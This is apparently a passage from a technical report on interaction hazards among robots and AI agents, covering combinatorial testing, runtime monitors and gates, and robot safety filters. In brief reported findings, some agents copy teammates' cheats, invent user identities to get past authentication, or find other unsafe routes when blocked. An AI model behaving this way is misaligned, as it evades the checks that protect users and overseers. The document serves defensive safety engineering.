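1. A LightDrone is a type of drone, and drones are a type of flying robot. Flying robots must stay 1 metre from people, so the LightDrone must too.
2. Chemicals are a type of hazardous load, so a robot that carries them becomes a "hazard carrier".
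3. If a robot carries a load and the load is near a person, the robot is responsible for the distance between them.
4. A hazard carrier must keep its load 2 metres from people, so the LightDrone must keep the chemicals at that distance.

The last rule applies only when a robot is carrying a hazardous load near a person. A table of pairs could not easily express it, because the robot may go within 2 metres of the person when it isn't carrying such a load, and the rule doesn't apply to a container on a shelf. The program can build the three-way rule from "carries" and "near" when it is needed and drop it after the delivery.

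Picking up a load can create a rule that the robot immediately breaks. If a person is standing 1 metre from a container when a robot lifts it, the robot is already too close. OntoCBF therefore checks which rules a pickup would create and delays the pickup until the robot can obey them. Without this check, 72% to 98% of simulated runs included a violation, depending on the scenario.

### Tests with new robots and loads

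Wu and colleagues compared OntoCBF with a hand-written table of distances and braking abilities for the robots and loads in the original design. The table used default values for anything not listed. They also tested a cautious table, which treated every unlisted robot or load like the most restricted one on the list. Each figure is the share of 100 runs that included a violation.

| Scenario | Hand-written table | Cautious table | OntoCBF |
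|---|---|---|---|
| Original team | 20% | 20% | 22% |
| Two new drones and a forklift | 89% | 17% | 20% |
| A new type of hazardous load | 99% | 20% | 22% |
| New combinations of drones and hazardous loads | 100% | 28% | 40% |

The ordinary table performed as well as OntoCBF on the original team, but it left out some cases. It had no rule that new drones should stay 1 metre from people, so it used a default of half a metre. In the last scenario, a drone picked up a hazardous load. The original table covered drones and hazardous loads separately but had no entry for the pair, so it let the load come within 0.8 metres of people instead of keeping it 2 metres away.

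The result depends partly on the defaults. Using an average as the default for unknown robots is an obvious risk, and the cautious table avoided most of it. That table had fewer violations than OntoCBF in every scenario, but with 100 runs each, only the difference in the last row is large enough to suggest more than chance.

The cautious table also led to fewer deliveries than OntoCBF in two of the scenarios: 65% as many with the new robots and 91% as many with the new combinations. The warehouse had a restricted zone that ground robots had to avoid but drones could cross. The table did not classify the new drones as drones, so they were stopped at the zone. Its cautious braking assumption was safe only because none of the new robots had weaker brakes than the weakest-braking original robot.

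Another version of OntoCBF treated every load as hazardous. It had slightly fewer violations, but with the original team it made only 66% as many deliveries of ordinary loads. Knowing the load types therefore mainly helped the robots deliver more at a similar level of safety. For a small warehouse where lost deliveries matter little, a table that treats every load as hazardous may be the better choice.

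Wu and colleagues saw a larger difference when they removed the rule that connects "carries" with "near". All 100 runs in every scenario then included a violation, even with the original team. Writing the rules took somewhat less work than extending the table. Ten statements covered the three new scenarios, while the table needed 18 entries.

The violations that remained with OntoCBF all followed conflicts between rules, the same problem that can trap three robots.

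### When a type is misleading

A robot can belong to a type without having all of that type's abilities. The HeavyDrone, one of the new drones, must keep the same distances as other drones but can brake at only 1 m/s², compared with 2 m/s² for the standard drone. A program that let the HeavyDrone inherit the standard braking rate would start braking too late.

OntoCBF separately checks whether a new type can inherit the braking figure of its parent type. It can only if it brakes at least as hard as the parent, and otherwise it needs its own measurement. To test the check, Wu and colleagues simulated 91 encounters between a HeavyDrone and a person walking straight towards it. With the correct figure, the drone always kept its distance. With the standard drone's figure and a filter set to brake as late as possible, it came too close in 48% of the encounters.

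At the cautious setting used in the warehouse, the wrong figure made little difference, with violations in 23% of runs compared with 20% for the right figure. The filter started braking so early that it hid the error. If a company later adjusted the filter to let robots work faster, the same mistake could become dangerous, even though neither the drone nor its label had changed.

### Wrong labels and missing relations

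Rules about types depend on correct labels. In another test, a faulty transmitter reported for three seconds that the worker closest to a robot was also a Rover, one of the ground robots. A filter that used the new label let robots come within 0.3 metres of the worker, instead of keeping them at least 0.5 metres away, and no longer allowed for the worker suddenly moving towards them. In 60 of 100 runs, something came too close during the fault or in the two seconds after it.

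OntoCBF detected the contradiction all 100 times because its ontology states that nothing can be both a person and a robot. It then braked the whole team and kept using the last consistent labels until the fault ended. Only four runs included a violation in that period, and the robots made about 7% fewer deliveries than without the fault. But the check works only if the labels contradict each other, so it would have missed the error if the transmitter had reported the worker only as a Rover.

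A missing label is just as dangerous, because OntoCBF applies no distance rules to an object it knows only as "something". Wu and colleagues suggest that the labeling software should treat every unidentified object as a person, which would give that object the largest safety distances of anything the robots do not control.

The program also cannot derive a rule from a relation that nobody has defined. The warehouse ontology contains "carries" and "near" but not "above". If someone added cups and laptops, the robots could keep them a certain distance apart, but they could not distinguish a cup beside a laptop from one held over it. An engineer could easily add "above" after realizing that a cup could spill onto a laptop. Language models may help by suggesting missing relations for people to check before adding them.

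Some dangers depend on how components behave when they work together. An interface table for a team of AI agents could record that they read one another's accepted code, but not that most would copy a cheat they found there. An analyst using STPA could list "an agent copies a teammate's bad solution" as an unsafe action without knowing how often it would happen. A table could also show that two sellers' programs read each other's prices, but not that the programs would keep raising them, as happened with the $23 million textbook.

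A list of dangerous combinations tells engineers which components to test together. To test combinations that nobody has thought to list, engineers can use covering arrays, which are small sets of tests that include every combination of a chosen number of settings.

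## How many combinations have to be tested?

Twenty components form 190 pairs, 1,140 sets of three and 1,048,576 selections in all, counting the empty one. At one minute per test, the pairs would take about three hours and the sets of three 19 hours, but testing every selection would take about two years, or four years with a twenty-first component.

AI agents that update themselves collect components quickly. Zhang and colleagues count the combinations that include at least two kinds of component and at most one item of each kind. An agent with 20 memories, 20 prompts or skills, and 20 tools has 3 × 20 × 20 = 1,200 such pairs and 20 × 20 × 20 = 8,000 sets of three, or 9,200 combinations in total. A new memory can go with any one of the 20 prompts or skills, or none, and with any one of the 20 tools, or none. Excluding the memory by itself, this adds 21 × 21 − 1 = 440 combinations to check.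 The count of 9,200 leaves out 570 pairs of the same kind, such as two memories, which can also be dangerous.

### Covering arrays

Testers need far fewer tests than there are combinations, because each test contains many combinations. A test that sets ten switches includes 45 pairs of settings and 120 sets of three. A covering array is a small set of tests that together include every combination of a chosen size. *Practical Combinatorial Testing* (Kuhn, Kacker and Lei, 2010), a handbook from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), gives an example with three switches, where 0 means off and 1 means on.

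| Test (all three switches) | Switches 1 and 2 | Switches 1 and 3 | Switches 2 and 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 00 | 00 | 00 |
| 011 | 01 | 01 | 11 |
| 101 | 10 | 11 | 01 |
| 110 | 11 | 10 | 10 |

In the tests 000, 011, 101 and 110, each pair of switches takes the values 00, 01, 10 and 11, so the four tests cover every pair of settings. But no test turns on all three switches. If the switches stand for fuel, oxygen and a spark, all four tests pass and the fire hazard goes undetected. Reversing every value gives another complete pairwise array (111, 100, 010 and 001), and its first test starts the fire. Pairwise testing can therefore find a three-way hazard only by luck.

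The savings grow with the number of settings. Testing every combination of ten on/off settings would take 1,024 tests. *A Survey of Binary Covering Arrays* (Lawrence, Kacker and colleagues, 2011) gives the minimum as 6 tests to cover all pairs, 12 for all sets of three and 24 for all sets of four. The three-way array printed in NIST's handbook has 13 tests, one more than the minimum.

For 20 on/off settings, 8 tests cover all pairs and 18 cover all sets of three. Mathematicians have known of an 18-test array since at least 1993. Hiess and Kampel (2025), in *Determining Covering Array Numbers via Balanced Covering Arrays*, proved that 17 tests are not enough, using a computation that ran for almost 512 days.

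The number of tests grows slowly as settings are added but quickly as more settings are tested in combination, especially when each setting has many values. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo (2004), in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, consider a device with 20 inputs that can each take ten values. One tool covers all pairs with 180 tests, but covering all sets of four might take 20,000.

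The number of tests needed also depends on whether components can be present together. If the agent with 60 stored items uses exactly one memory, one prompt and one tool at a time, each test contains only three pairs. Covering all 1,200 pairs takes at least 400 tests, and covering every set of three takes all 8,000. If each of the 60 items can be switched on or off independently, ten tests cover every pair, according to a formula that Hiess and Kampel give. These tests also switch components off, so they can show what happens when a guard is missing.

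### How many factors real failures needed

To choose an order, a tester needs to know roughly how many factors (conditions such as input values or configuration settings) usually have to coincide to cause a failure. NIST researchers began studying this in 1999. The table, from their 2010 handbook, shows the percentage of failures that required no more than the given number of factors.

| System | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
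|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical devices | 66 | 97 | 99 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Web browser | 29 | 76 | 95 | 97 | 99 | 100 |
| Web server | 42 | 70 | 89 | 96 | 96 | 100 |
| NASA scientific database | 68 | 93 | 98 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Network security | 17 | 62 | 87 | 98 | 100 | 100 |
| Aircraft collision avoidance | not reported | 53 | 74 | 89 | 100 | 100 |

The medical-device figures come from 109 product recalls, and the NASA figures from 329 error reports on a system still in development. Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, classified 194 bugs in the Mozilla browser and 171 in the Apache server. The collision-avoidance errors are weaker evidence because researchers planted them, as NIST's *Number of Interactions Involved in Software Failures* notes.

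No failure in these studies needed more than six factors. Kacker and Kuhn wrote in *Estimating t-way Fault Profile Evolution During Testing* (2016) that nobody had reported one that did. NIST therefore recommends covering all combinations of four to six factors. In *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance*, NIST calls this "effectively exhaustive" testing but acknowledges that it may not find every defect.

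These percentages overstate how well pairwise testing catches interaction hazards, because they include single-factor failures, which a component gate could catch. Among the failures that needed at least two factors, the share that needed three or more was about 9% for medical devices, 22% for the NASA database, 34% for the browser, 46% for network security and 51% for the server. Pairwise tests would trigger some of these failures by chance, but they aren't guaranteed to trigger any given one.

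Bug reports cover only the failures that someone noticed, and failures triggered by few factors are probably easier to notice. But people who reported server bugs often listed their whole configuration, so some of the listed factors may have been irrelevant. The medical-device study left out 233 of 342 recalls because the records did not show what had triggered the failure.

Halin, Nuttinck and colleagues (2017), in *Test them all, is it worth it?*, avoided the problem of unnoticed failures by testing every configuration of JHipster, a program that generates web applications. Of 26,257 configurations, 35.7% failed. Six interactions, each involving at most four options, explained most of the failures. The project's own 12 test configurations had missed all six, and its developers took several weeks to find and fix them. Testing every configuration took 80 machines four nights, after eight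 person-months of preparation. These results are good evidence for the NIST pattern, but they come from only one program.

### Why AI agents may not follow the pattern

One possible reason so few failures depend on many variables is that few decisions in software do. Kuhn and colleagues examined 7,685 conditions, such as "if the pressure is below 10", in aircraft software. About 74% used a single variable and 98% used at most three.

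A language model does not choose its next action through a list of short conditions like these. Any part of a long conversation may influence the choice, along with the agent's memories and instructions. Hazards among agents could still need only a few factors, but the explanation from ordinary software gives little reason to expect that. Zhang and colleagues tested sets of at most three updates, so their results do not show where the pattern ends.

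Some hazards among robots and vehicles already involve more than six components. In the worked example of the robotaxi queue, about 400 cars together overloaded the remote assistants. A covering array of order six would not guarantee finding that hazard, but a tester would not need one. The cars are alike and each adds to the load, so one test with the whole fleet at its busiest would be enough. Covering arrays are more useful when the components differ and nobody knows which ones matter.

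Agents also change during a test. After reading a teammate's accepted cheat, an agent may behave differently from a fresh copy with the same settings. *Complex Agents, Shallow Tests* (2026) measured how thoroughly existing tests exercise agent harnesses. Of 98 conditions that control how agents coordinate their work, the tests fully covered 14 and left 62 uncovered. One likely reason is that these conditions depend on earlier messages and accumulated results, which testers find hard to reproduce.

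Bugs that depend on indirect circumstances cause similar trouble in ordinary software. Ratliff, Kuhn and colleagues (2016) found that these bugs tend to need more factors to trigger them, and that combinatorial tests reliably find them only if the indirect factors are present during the test.

A company that lacks the resources to test everything at a high order can reserve high-order testing for where harm would be worst. NIST's free test generator can cover all sets of four among some settings and only pairs among the rest. A tester might use a hazard analysis to decide which tools need the higher order, such as those that move money or delete files.

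### What a covering array leaves out

An ordinary covering array specifies which settings occur together, but not the order of events. Ten events can occur in 3,628,800 orders, but two tests cover both orders of every pair if the second runs the events in reverse. Covering every order of any three events takes more tests, which a separate NIST tool can generate. Mars Polar Lander needed a test of event order, because the danger arose only when the legs unfolded before the software enabled the engine shutdown.

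Testers can try only a few representative values of timing and other continuous quantities. In one of NIST's examples, a program fails only if the pressure is below 10 and the volume is above 300. If the tester tries only pressures of 20 and 50, no volume will trigger the fault. The lander's false signal likewise mattered only if it lasted long enough.

A single pass through the array is not enough when behavior is random. If a set of three components causes harm in one run out of ten, running it once would probably show nothing. It takes 29 runs to have a 95% chance of seeing the harm at least once, since 0.9²⁹ is just under 5%. Repeating all 12 tests in the three-way array for ten settings 29 times would take 348 runs. This is fewer than the 1,024 runs needed to test every combination once, but testing each combination once would not give the same assurance.

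Randomness also makes it harder to identify the cause of a failure. In an ordinary program, a tester can list all the combinations in the failed test and cross out any that also appeared in a passing test. With an agent, a dangerous combination may have passed by chance, so crossing it out could remove the real cause.

A test may also fail to exercise a combination that is nominally present, as happened when faulty wiring cut off the signal from the lander's legs. An agent may likewise have a memory and a tool available but use neither. *Testing Agentic Workflows with Structural Coverage Criteria* (2026) proposes mapping the agents, tools and permitted handovers, then recording which connections each test uses, since agents can complete a task without using them all. *FLARE* (2026) describes a program that uses such records to generate further tests. The program found failures in how agents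 interacted and used tools, as well as ordinary crashes.

Like an interface table, the array can include only settings that someone has listed. Someone also has to decide what the right outcome is. A crash is easy to recognize, but an agent that makes an unauthorized payment may look as if it has completed its task.

### What a random sample can show

A tester can choose combinations at random instead of building an array. Twelve random tests of ten switches have about an 80% chance of including any particular setting of three switches (1 − (7/8)¹²), whereas the best 12-test array always includes it. Covering the last few combinations by chance takes many more tests. For ten settings with four values each, Kuhn and colleagues report that an array of 151 tests covers every three-way combination of values, while random selection needs more than 900.

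Random sampling is better suited to estimating how common failures are. In the experiment with agent updates, 1.53% of the eligible pairs on one benchmark failed. If each case has a 1.53% chance of failing, independently of the others, the chance of seeing at least one failure in n cases is:

1 − (1 − 0.0153)ⁿ

This reaches 95% at n = 195. The rate is uncertain because it comes from only 19 failures in 1,243 cases. Even if those cases were independent, the rate could plausibly be as low as 0.9%, which would require about 325 cases, or as high as 2.4%, which would require about 125. Close variants of one task are not independent, so a tester who used them would need more.

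Finding no failures in 195 different combinations chosen at random would be modestly reassuring. If 1.5% of the agent's 9,200 combinations are dangerous, or about 140, a sample of this size would miss them all about one time in twenty. If only one is dangerous, the sample has a 2% chance of including it, and a 95% chance would require testing 8,740 combinations. A random sample can therefore show that failures are not widespread, but it is a poor way to rule out a rare and catastrophic one.

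### Searching where failures are likely

A tester can do better by using earlier results to choose the next test. *Diversity-Guided Search-Based Testing of Large Language Model Applications* (Sorokin, Vasilev and colleagues, 2026) describes each request to an AI system by features such as its topic, tone and spelling mistakes. The program scores the answers and keeps the requests that came closest to causing a failure. It mixes the features of those requests and makes random changes to create new ones, then tests them and repeats the process.

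Eight features with five values each have 390,625 combinations. At five seconds per test, trying them all would take more than 22 days. Covering every combination of values within each set of four features would take at least 625 tests, or about 52 minutes. *STELLAR* (2026), which presents an earlier version of the search program, used four-way combinatorial testing as a comparison.

Sorokin and colleagues ran more than a million tests on chatbots and in-car assistants. Guided search found substantially more failures than random or combinatorial testing in nearly all of 18 setups, but a search can keep finding versions of the same failure. When they also rewarded requests for being unlike earlier ones, the search found fewer failures but more types of failure in all five systems. For safety, finding more types is probably more useful. The experiment varied the features of requests rather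 than combining separately approved components, so it does not show how well the method finds interaction hazards.

Robot simulations provide a natural score for this kind of search, which is the smallest gap between any two robots during a run. Suppose a violation occurs in one run out of 10,000. Estimating that rate with a typical error of 10% would take about a million ordinary runs. Engineers can reduce the work with a method called splitting:

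1. Choose three warning distances, each smaller than the last, with the violation itself as the fourth and final stage.
2. Run the simulation many times and save the state of each run that reaches the first distance.
3. Restart from those saved states with new random movements, and save the runs that reach the next distance.
4. Repeat until some runs end in a violation, then multiply the success rates of all the stages.

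If one run in ten succeeds at each of the four stages, the overall probability is 0.1⁴, or one in 10,000. In the ideal case, about 3,600 runs per stage, or 14,400 in total, give the same accuracy as the million ordinary runs. The reduction is smaller if many restarted runs come from the same few near misses.

Searching for near misses works only if danger builds up gradually. Two robots have to come close before they collide, but fuel and oxygen show no sign of fire until there is a spark. Adding Bob to an authorized group also produces no near miss until another update adds the company's account to the list. There are no near misses to guide the search in such cases, but a covering array of sufficient order will still include the combination.

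Testers can also choose which cases to run more often. *Prioritizing Repeated LLM Evaluation for Hidden Failure Discovery* (2026) studied prompts that had caused no failure in five attempts but might cause one in further attempts. A program ranked them by their wording and their similarity to other prompts. Retesting the top 10% found 25.4% of the known hidden failures in a Qwen model and 18.7% in a Gemma model, compared with the 10% expected from choosing at random. Most of the known hidden failures in both models were in prompts that the program ranked lower.

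## Can a gate check combinations while the system runs?

A gate that checks combinations while the system runs has far fewer to check than a tester does, because the items in most possible combinations never act together. If Bob never asks for a payment from the company's account, nobody needs to work out whether he could get one. The agent with 20 memories, 20 prompts or skills, and 20 tools has 9,200 combinations in all, but an action that uses one item of each kind involves only four of them: three pairs and one set of three.

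Many safeguards for AI agents are component gates. *Multi-Aspect Runtime Verification for Simulation-Based V&V of LLM-Enabled Autonomous Agents* (2026) gives the examples of AgentSpec, which applies a developer's rules to individual tool calls, and Progent, which limits the tools an agent can reach. A typical rule blocks payments above a certain amount. *Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) points out that the danger of an action often depends on earlier events. A transfer may be dangerous because of where the payee's details came from, and a deletion because nobody approved it. To catch these cases, a gate needs a record of earlier events.

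### A monitor for agents that update themselves

Zhang and colleagues built a monitor for agents that change their own memories, prompts, skills and tools. It works in five steps:

1. Store each version of each item as a point in a graph. A link can join more than two points, so one link can represent a three-way interaction.
2. When an update adds an item, search only the part of the graph within three steps of related items, and propose links between the new item and what is there.
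3. Ask a small language model which proposed links are plausible, and discard the rest.
4. While the agent works, note each item as it comes into use, and look up only the links that include it.
5. Once every item in a link is in use for the same decision, check the planned action before it takes effect. Block the action if it is unsafe.

In Bob's case, the update that adds the company's account would create a link to the prompt that lists him as a member of the group. The link has no effect until a request uses both the account and the prompt, and then the monitor checks the payment.

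Zhang and colleagues compared the monitor with three alternatives. One checks every action, SHE retests the whole harness after each update, and HarnessLens tests only the behavior that an update seems likely to affect. Without any safeguard, 43 of the eligible pairs of updates caused a failure. The ranges in the table cover the three benchmarks.

| Safeguard | Failures left, out of 43 | Cases in which the agent still did its task | Seconds added per task |
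|---|---|---|---|
| Check every action | 1 | 46–63% | 81–140 |
| SHE | 12 | 46–61% | 77–138 |
| HarnessLens | 14 | 36–53% | 17–34 |
| Interaction monitor | 3 | 55–63% | 20–33 |

The monitor checked between 20.1% and 33.6% of actions, depending on the benchmark. At most 1.27% of eligible cases still failed (2 of 157, on AgentDojo). HarnessLens took about as long but missed more failures. SHE was slow because it ran up to 1,200 tests after each update, while the monitor ran at most 185.

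These results probably overstate how well the monitor would work in practice. In step 5 it judged each action by the benchmark's own safety criterion, which also determined what counted as a failure. The experiment therefore mainly shows that the monitor checks at the right moments. A company would not have that criterion, and its own checker would make mistakes. Zhang and colleagues also don't report how often the agent completed its task with both updates and no safeguard, so it is unclear how much useful work the monitor blocked. They designed the graph to represent three-way interactions but tested the monitor only on pairs.

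The monitor cannot catch an interaction that is missing from its graph. Every link must include at least two kinds of item, so two memories that are dangerous together would not trigger a check. The language model in step 3 may also discard a link that matters. On AgentDojo, extending the search from two steps to three reduced the number of failures from four to two. A four-step search still left two failures, and it raised the share of actions the monitor had to check from 33.6% to 47.6%.

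### What a gate can and cannot prevent

In *What Can Be Enforced?*, Ray (2026) works out which rules a gate can enforce if it must decide before each irreversible action. The gate can enforce rules about what must never happen, provided it can recognize a violation from the record so far. For example, a company might limit how much an agent can send to any one recipient in a day. The gate keeps a running total for each recipient and blocks any payment that would exceed the limit. This is a simple joint check, since payments that are each under the limit can exceed it together.

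A gate of this kind cannot guarantee that every payment is eventually confirmed. If it allows a payment, the confirmation may never come, and if it blocks the payment, it may stop one that someone would have confirmed. A system that can hold the payment until the confirmation arrives would avoid this problem, but some actions cannot be delayed.

Ray also shows that tests without a gate may not predict how an agent behaves with one, because a blocked agent tries something else. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* describes tests in which safeguards stopped up to 94% of individually unsafe actions, yet in most settings agents completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly. Some agents invented user identities to get past authentication checks, and others found a different unsafe route.

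Blocking an action can also leave a job half done. *One Monitor Does Not Fit All* (2026) demonstrates this with an agent responding to a computer security incident. The gate allowed a destructive repair, then blocked the agent's report of it because the report contained a secret, so the repair remained in effect but unreported. This was one of four prepared demonstrations, so we can't tell from it how often such cases arise. A gate could avoid this problem by requiring an acceptable draft of the report before allowing the repair.

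### How much room a robot has left

A robot can also make an acceptable move that leaves it with no acceptable next one. An ordinary safety filter detects such a conflict only when it has already happened. Yang and He (2026), in *Joint-Feasibility Margin Feedback for Bounded-Input Second-Order Control Barrier Functions*, measure how close a robot is to one. Their joint-feasibility margin is the largest slack that a single command can leave in all constraints at once:

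margin = the maximum, over all possible commands, of the smallest value of (acceleration supplied − acceleration required) across the constraints

Some command meets every constraint exactly when the margin is zero or more. For example, the middle robot in the row of three could accelerate at up to 1 m/s², but the filter required about 0.87 m/s² to the left and the same to the right. Either constraint alone has a margin of 0.13. The best compromise is not to accelerate, which falls 0.87 short of both, so the joint margin is −0.87.

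In Yang and He's example, a drone must stay within 500 metres of two communication stations, which are 200 metres apart. It is flying at 20.45 m/s directly away from the midpoint between them, and can accelerate at up to 2 m/s² forwards or backwards and up to 2 m/s² sideways. Its task is to keep going, and the ordinary filter lets it speed up for another half-second. It is then 460 metres from each station, and the filter requires it to accelerate at 2.14 m/s² or more towards both.

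| Command | Acceleration towards station A (m/s²) | Acceleration towards station B (m/s²) | Smallest slack (m/s²) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake fully and move sideways towards A | 2.39 | 1.52 | −0.62 |
| Brake fully in a straight line | 1.95 | 1.95 | −0.19 |
| Brake fully and move sideways towards B | 1.52 | 2.39 | −0.62 |

If only station A mattered, the first command would leave 0.25 m/s² to spare. But moving sideways towards one station means moving away from the other, so the best command for both is to brake in a straight line, with a joint margin of −0.189 m/s². Yang and He repeated the example with the drone slightly off centre, and the single-station margins ranged from 0.148 to 0.343 m/s².

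Their controller tries to prevent this by predicting the margin that each of nine commands would leave half a second later. The commands are evenly spaced between the ordinary filter's command and the command with the largest current margin. Of the commands whose predicted margin reaches a chosen threshold, the controller picks the one closest to the ordinary filter's. If none reaches it, the controller picks the one with the largest predicted margin. In the example, this kept the next margin at 1.462 m/s².

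Even so, the drone could not have stayed in range. At 20.45 m/s it needs about 105 metres to stop (20.45² ÷ 4), and it was about 51 metres from the limit when the example began. A positive margin means an acceptable command exists now, but the robot may already be unable to avoid a violation later.

### Twenty paired trials

Yang and He also simulated four drones that had to reach a stationary ship while staying linked to each other and to two fixed stations. Links could be at most 850 metres long. To finish, one drone had to stay within 50 metres of the ship for 30 seconds. They tried each of 20 starting positions with the ordinary filter alone and with the margin controller added.

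When the ship was about 1,100 metres away, both versions finished every time and the margin controller never intervened. At about 1,220 metres, the ordinary filter ran out of acceptable commands in all 20 trials, after 32 or 32.5 seconds. The margin controller first intervened one to two seconds before that point and finished all 20 trials, intervening 30 to 35 times in each.

The trials are good evidence that a short look ahead can prevent a conflict, but they cover little more than one case. The starting positions differed by at most 2 metres in each direction, and Yang and He tried only one threshold in these trials, without wind or other disturbances. When the ordinary filter failed, the critical link was still only 825 to 832 metres long, so the results show that the filter had no acceptable command, not that the drones would have lost contact.

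Sah and Keshavan calculate a similar margin for a whole team of robots, and their method identifies which interactions cause a conflict. In 52 simulated conflicts, loosening the constraint it identified made it possible to meet the others 94% of the time. Loosening the constraint for the closest pair of robots, or choosing by other simple rules, worked only 4% to 6% of the time. A gate that always slowed the two closest robots would therefore often slow the wrong ones.

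### Ruling out conflicts in advance

Some researchers try to prove, before a robot moves, that its constraints will always be compatible. *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems* (Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames, 2025) proves this for constraints that keep several quantities between fixed limits, such as a drone's height and sideways position. The proof assumes the controller can steer each quantity independently. It doesn't account for limits on motor power, so it would not cover the row of three robots, which run out of braking.

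Mousavi, Tan and Ames (2026), in *From Vertices to Convex Hulls*, include such limits and certify a whole region from calculations at its corners. They show that it is not enough for the constraints to be compatible at each corner. In their example, a system's position runs from 0 to 3, and two constraints limit the command:

| Position | Lowest command allowed | Highest command allowed |
|---|---|---|
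| 0 | 0 | 0.625 |
| 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.36 |
| 3 | 3 | 7 |

Acceptable commands exist at both ends but not in the middle. Mousavi and colleagues therefore add further conditions. One of their tests requires a single command that works at every corner. If the constraints also curve in suitable ways, that command works everywhere between the corners. This region fails the test because no command is both below 0.625 and above 3. Failing a test does not prove that a region contains a conflict, so a designer who relied on these tests might rule out some safe regions.

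*SafeSpace* (2026) adds variables that the controller can adjust to make several constraints compatible, instead of fixing every constraint in advance.

### Always keeping a way to stop

A recovery filter allows a move only if the robots could still stop safely afterwards. *A Capability-Aware Backup-Recoverability Filter for Heterogeneous Multi-Robot Navigation* (Kim, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a filter that gives each robot a stopping manoeuvre suited to its brakes and steering. At each step, the filter simulates the next move followed by these manoeuvres. If any nearby pair would come too close, it mixes more braking into the robots' commands until every pair would stay far enough apart.

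If all the robots can stop safely at the start, and each new pair can stop safely when it first comes within range, full braking is always available. The recovery filter would have kept the three robots in a row out of their trap by making them brake earlier. It tests every pair with the manoeuvres the robots would carry out, so its tests cannot depend on the middle robot moving in two directions at once.

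In 150 simulated trials with 10, 20 or 30 robots, the recovery filter prevented every violation. With an ordinary barrier filter, 86% of the 30-robot trials had at least one violation. But in the 30-robot trials, an average of only 85.6% of robots reached their goals with the recovery filter, compared with 90.2% with the ordinary one. Kim and colleagues also ran five real robots through a shared central area, though only as a demonstration. All five arrived safely with the recovery filter, and there was a collision without it.

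The filter has to decide for connected robots together. In another test, each robot chose its own mix of task command and braking, and assumed its neighbour would use the same one. The neighbour often chose a different mix, so the robots carried out a combination that neither had checked. At least one combination failed the recovery test in 13 of 50 trials with 20 robots, and in 26 of 50 trials with 30 robots. Separate run-time checks can therefore miss an interaction, just as separate approvals do.

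The guarantee applies only at the moments when the controller updates its commands. It doesn't rule out deadlock, where robots stay safe but block one another indefinitely. It also depends on every robot braking as planned, so it doesn't cover people who walk through the workspace and ignore the robots.

### Learning to avoid conflicts

People of that kind caused most of the conflicts in Wu and colleagues' simulated warehouse. The researchers trained a control policy by trial and error to keep robots out of situations where their filter, OntoCBF, had no acceptable command. The policy adjusted each robot's route towards its goal, and training penalized it for conflicts, violations and large corrections by the filter.

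With the policy, the filter failed to find an acceptable command 18% to 41% less often, depending on the scenario. Violations still occurred in 11% to 65% of runs, compared with 20% to 70% without the policy. The share of runs with violations fell from 22% to 12% with the original team, but only from 70% to 65% with 32 robots. The number of deliveries barely changed. Every run without the filter included a violation, so the policy could not replace the filter.

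### When no gate can act for everyone

A joint check needs information about every component in the combination. OntoCBF works from one shared list of facts about the warehouse, and Sah and Keshavan's method for dividing the work needs the positions and speeds of the whole team. The monitor for self-updating agents covers only one harness, so if two agents each refunded $100 on a $150 order, separate monitors on each agent would flag neither refund.

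Components with different owners may have no common gate. Neither of the sellers behind the $23 million textbook could block the other's price, though Amazon could have because it ran the marketplace. Aircraft from different airlines can coordinate their escape manoeuvres without a common owner because their TCAS units follow a shared standard. Delivery robots from competing companies would need a similar standard, including agreement on which robot gives way.

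Stopping everything is not always a safe fallback, as the stalled robotaxis in San Francisco showed. A recovery filter that classifies a stationary robot as safe suits a warehouse floor better than a traffic lane. A road vehicle would have to stop somewhere out of the way of traffic.

### Separation, reservations and fewer permissions

It is often simpler to prevent the components from interacting. A warehouse can keep people and robots in different aisles, and a company can give two agents separate accounts. Separation doesn't require predicting what the components will do, so it works even if they behave unexpectedly, as long as the barrier holds. It is a poor choice when the components have to work together.

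Reservations let components share something by taking turns. Railways have long divided tracks into sections and let only one train into each section at a time. A robot could likewise reserve the floor space it needs to make its next move and then stop, while other robots wait. Letting only one AI agent change a program at a time would keep agents from overwriting one another's work, although they would still need to resolve conflicting instructions.

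Reservations can create an interaction hazard of their own. If two robots each hold the section that the other needs next, both wait forever. One remedy is to number the sections and make every robot reserve them in ascending order. A robot then only waits for sections numbered higher than those it holds, so a circle of waiting robots cannot form. The drawback is that some sections stand empty while a robot holds them for later.

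Even a short delay can help a lot. In Wu and colleagues' warehouse, the rule that delays unsafe pickups prevented more violations with the original team than the learned policy did, though there were also more left to prevent.

For AI agents, the equivalent is to remove a permission, such as the ability to send data out, that completes a dangerous combination. This suits combinations that are known to be dangerous and rarely needed. A run-time monitor is more useful when an agent needs all of its permissions, or when its memories and tools change too often to list the dangerous combinations in advance.
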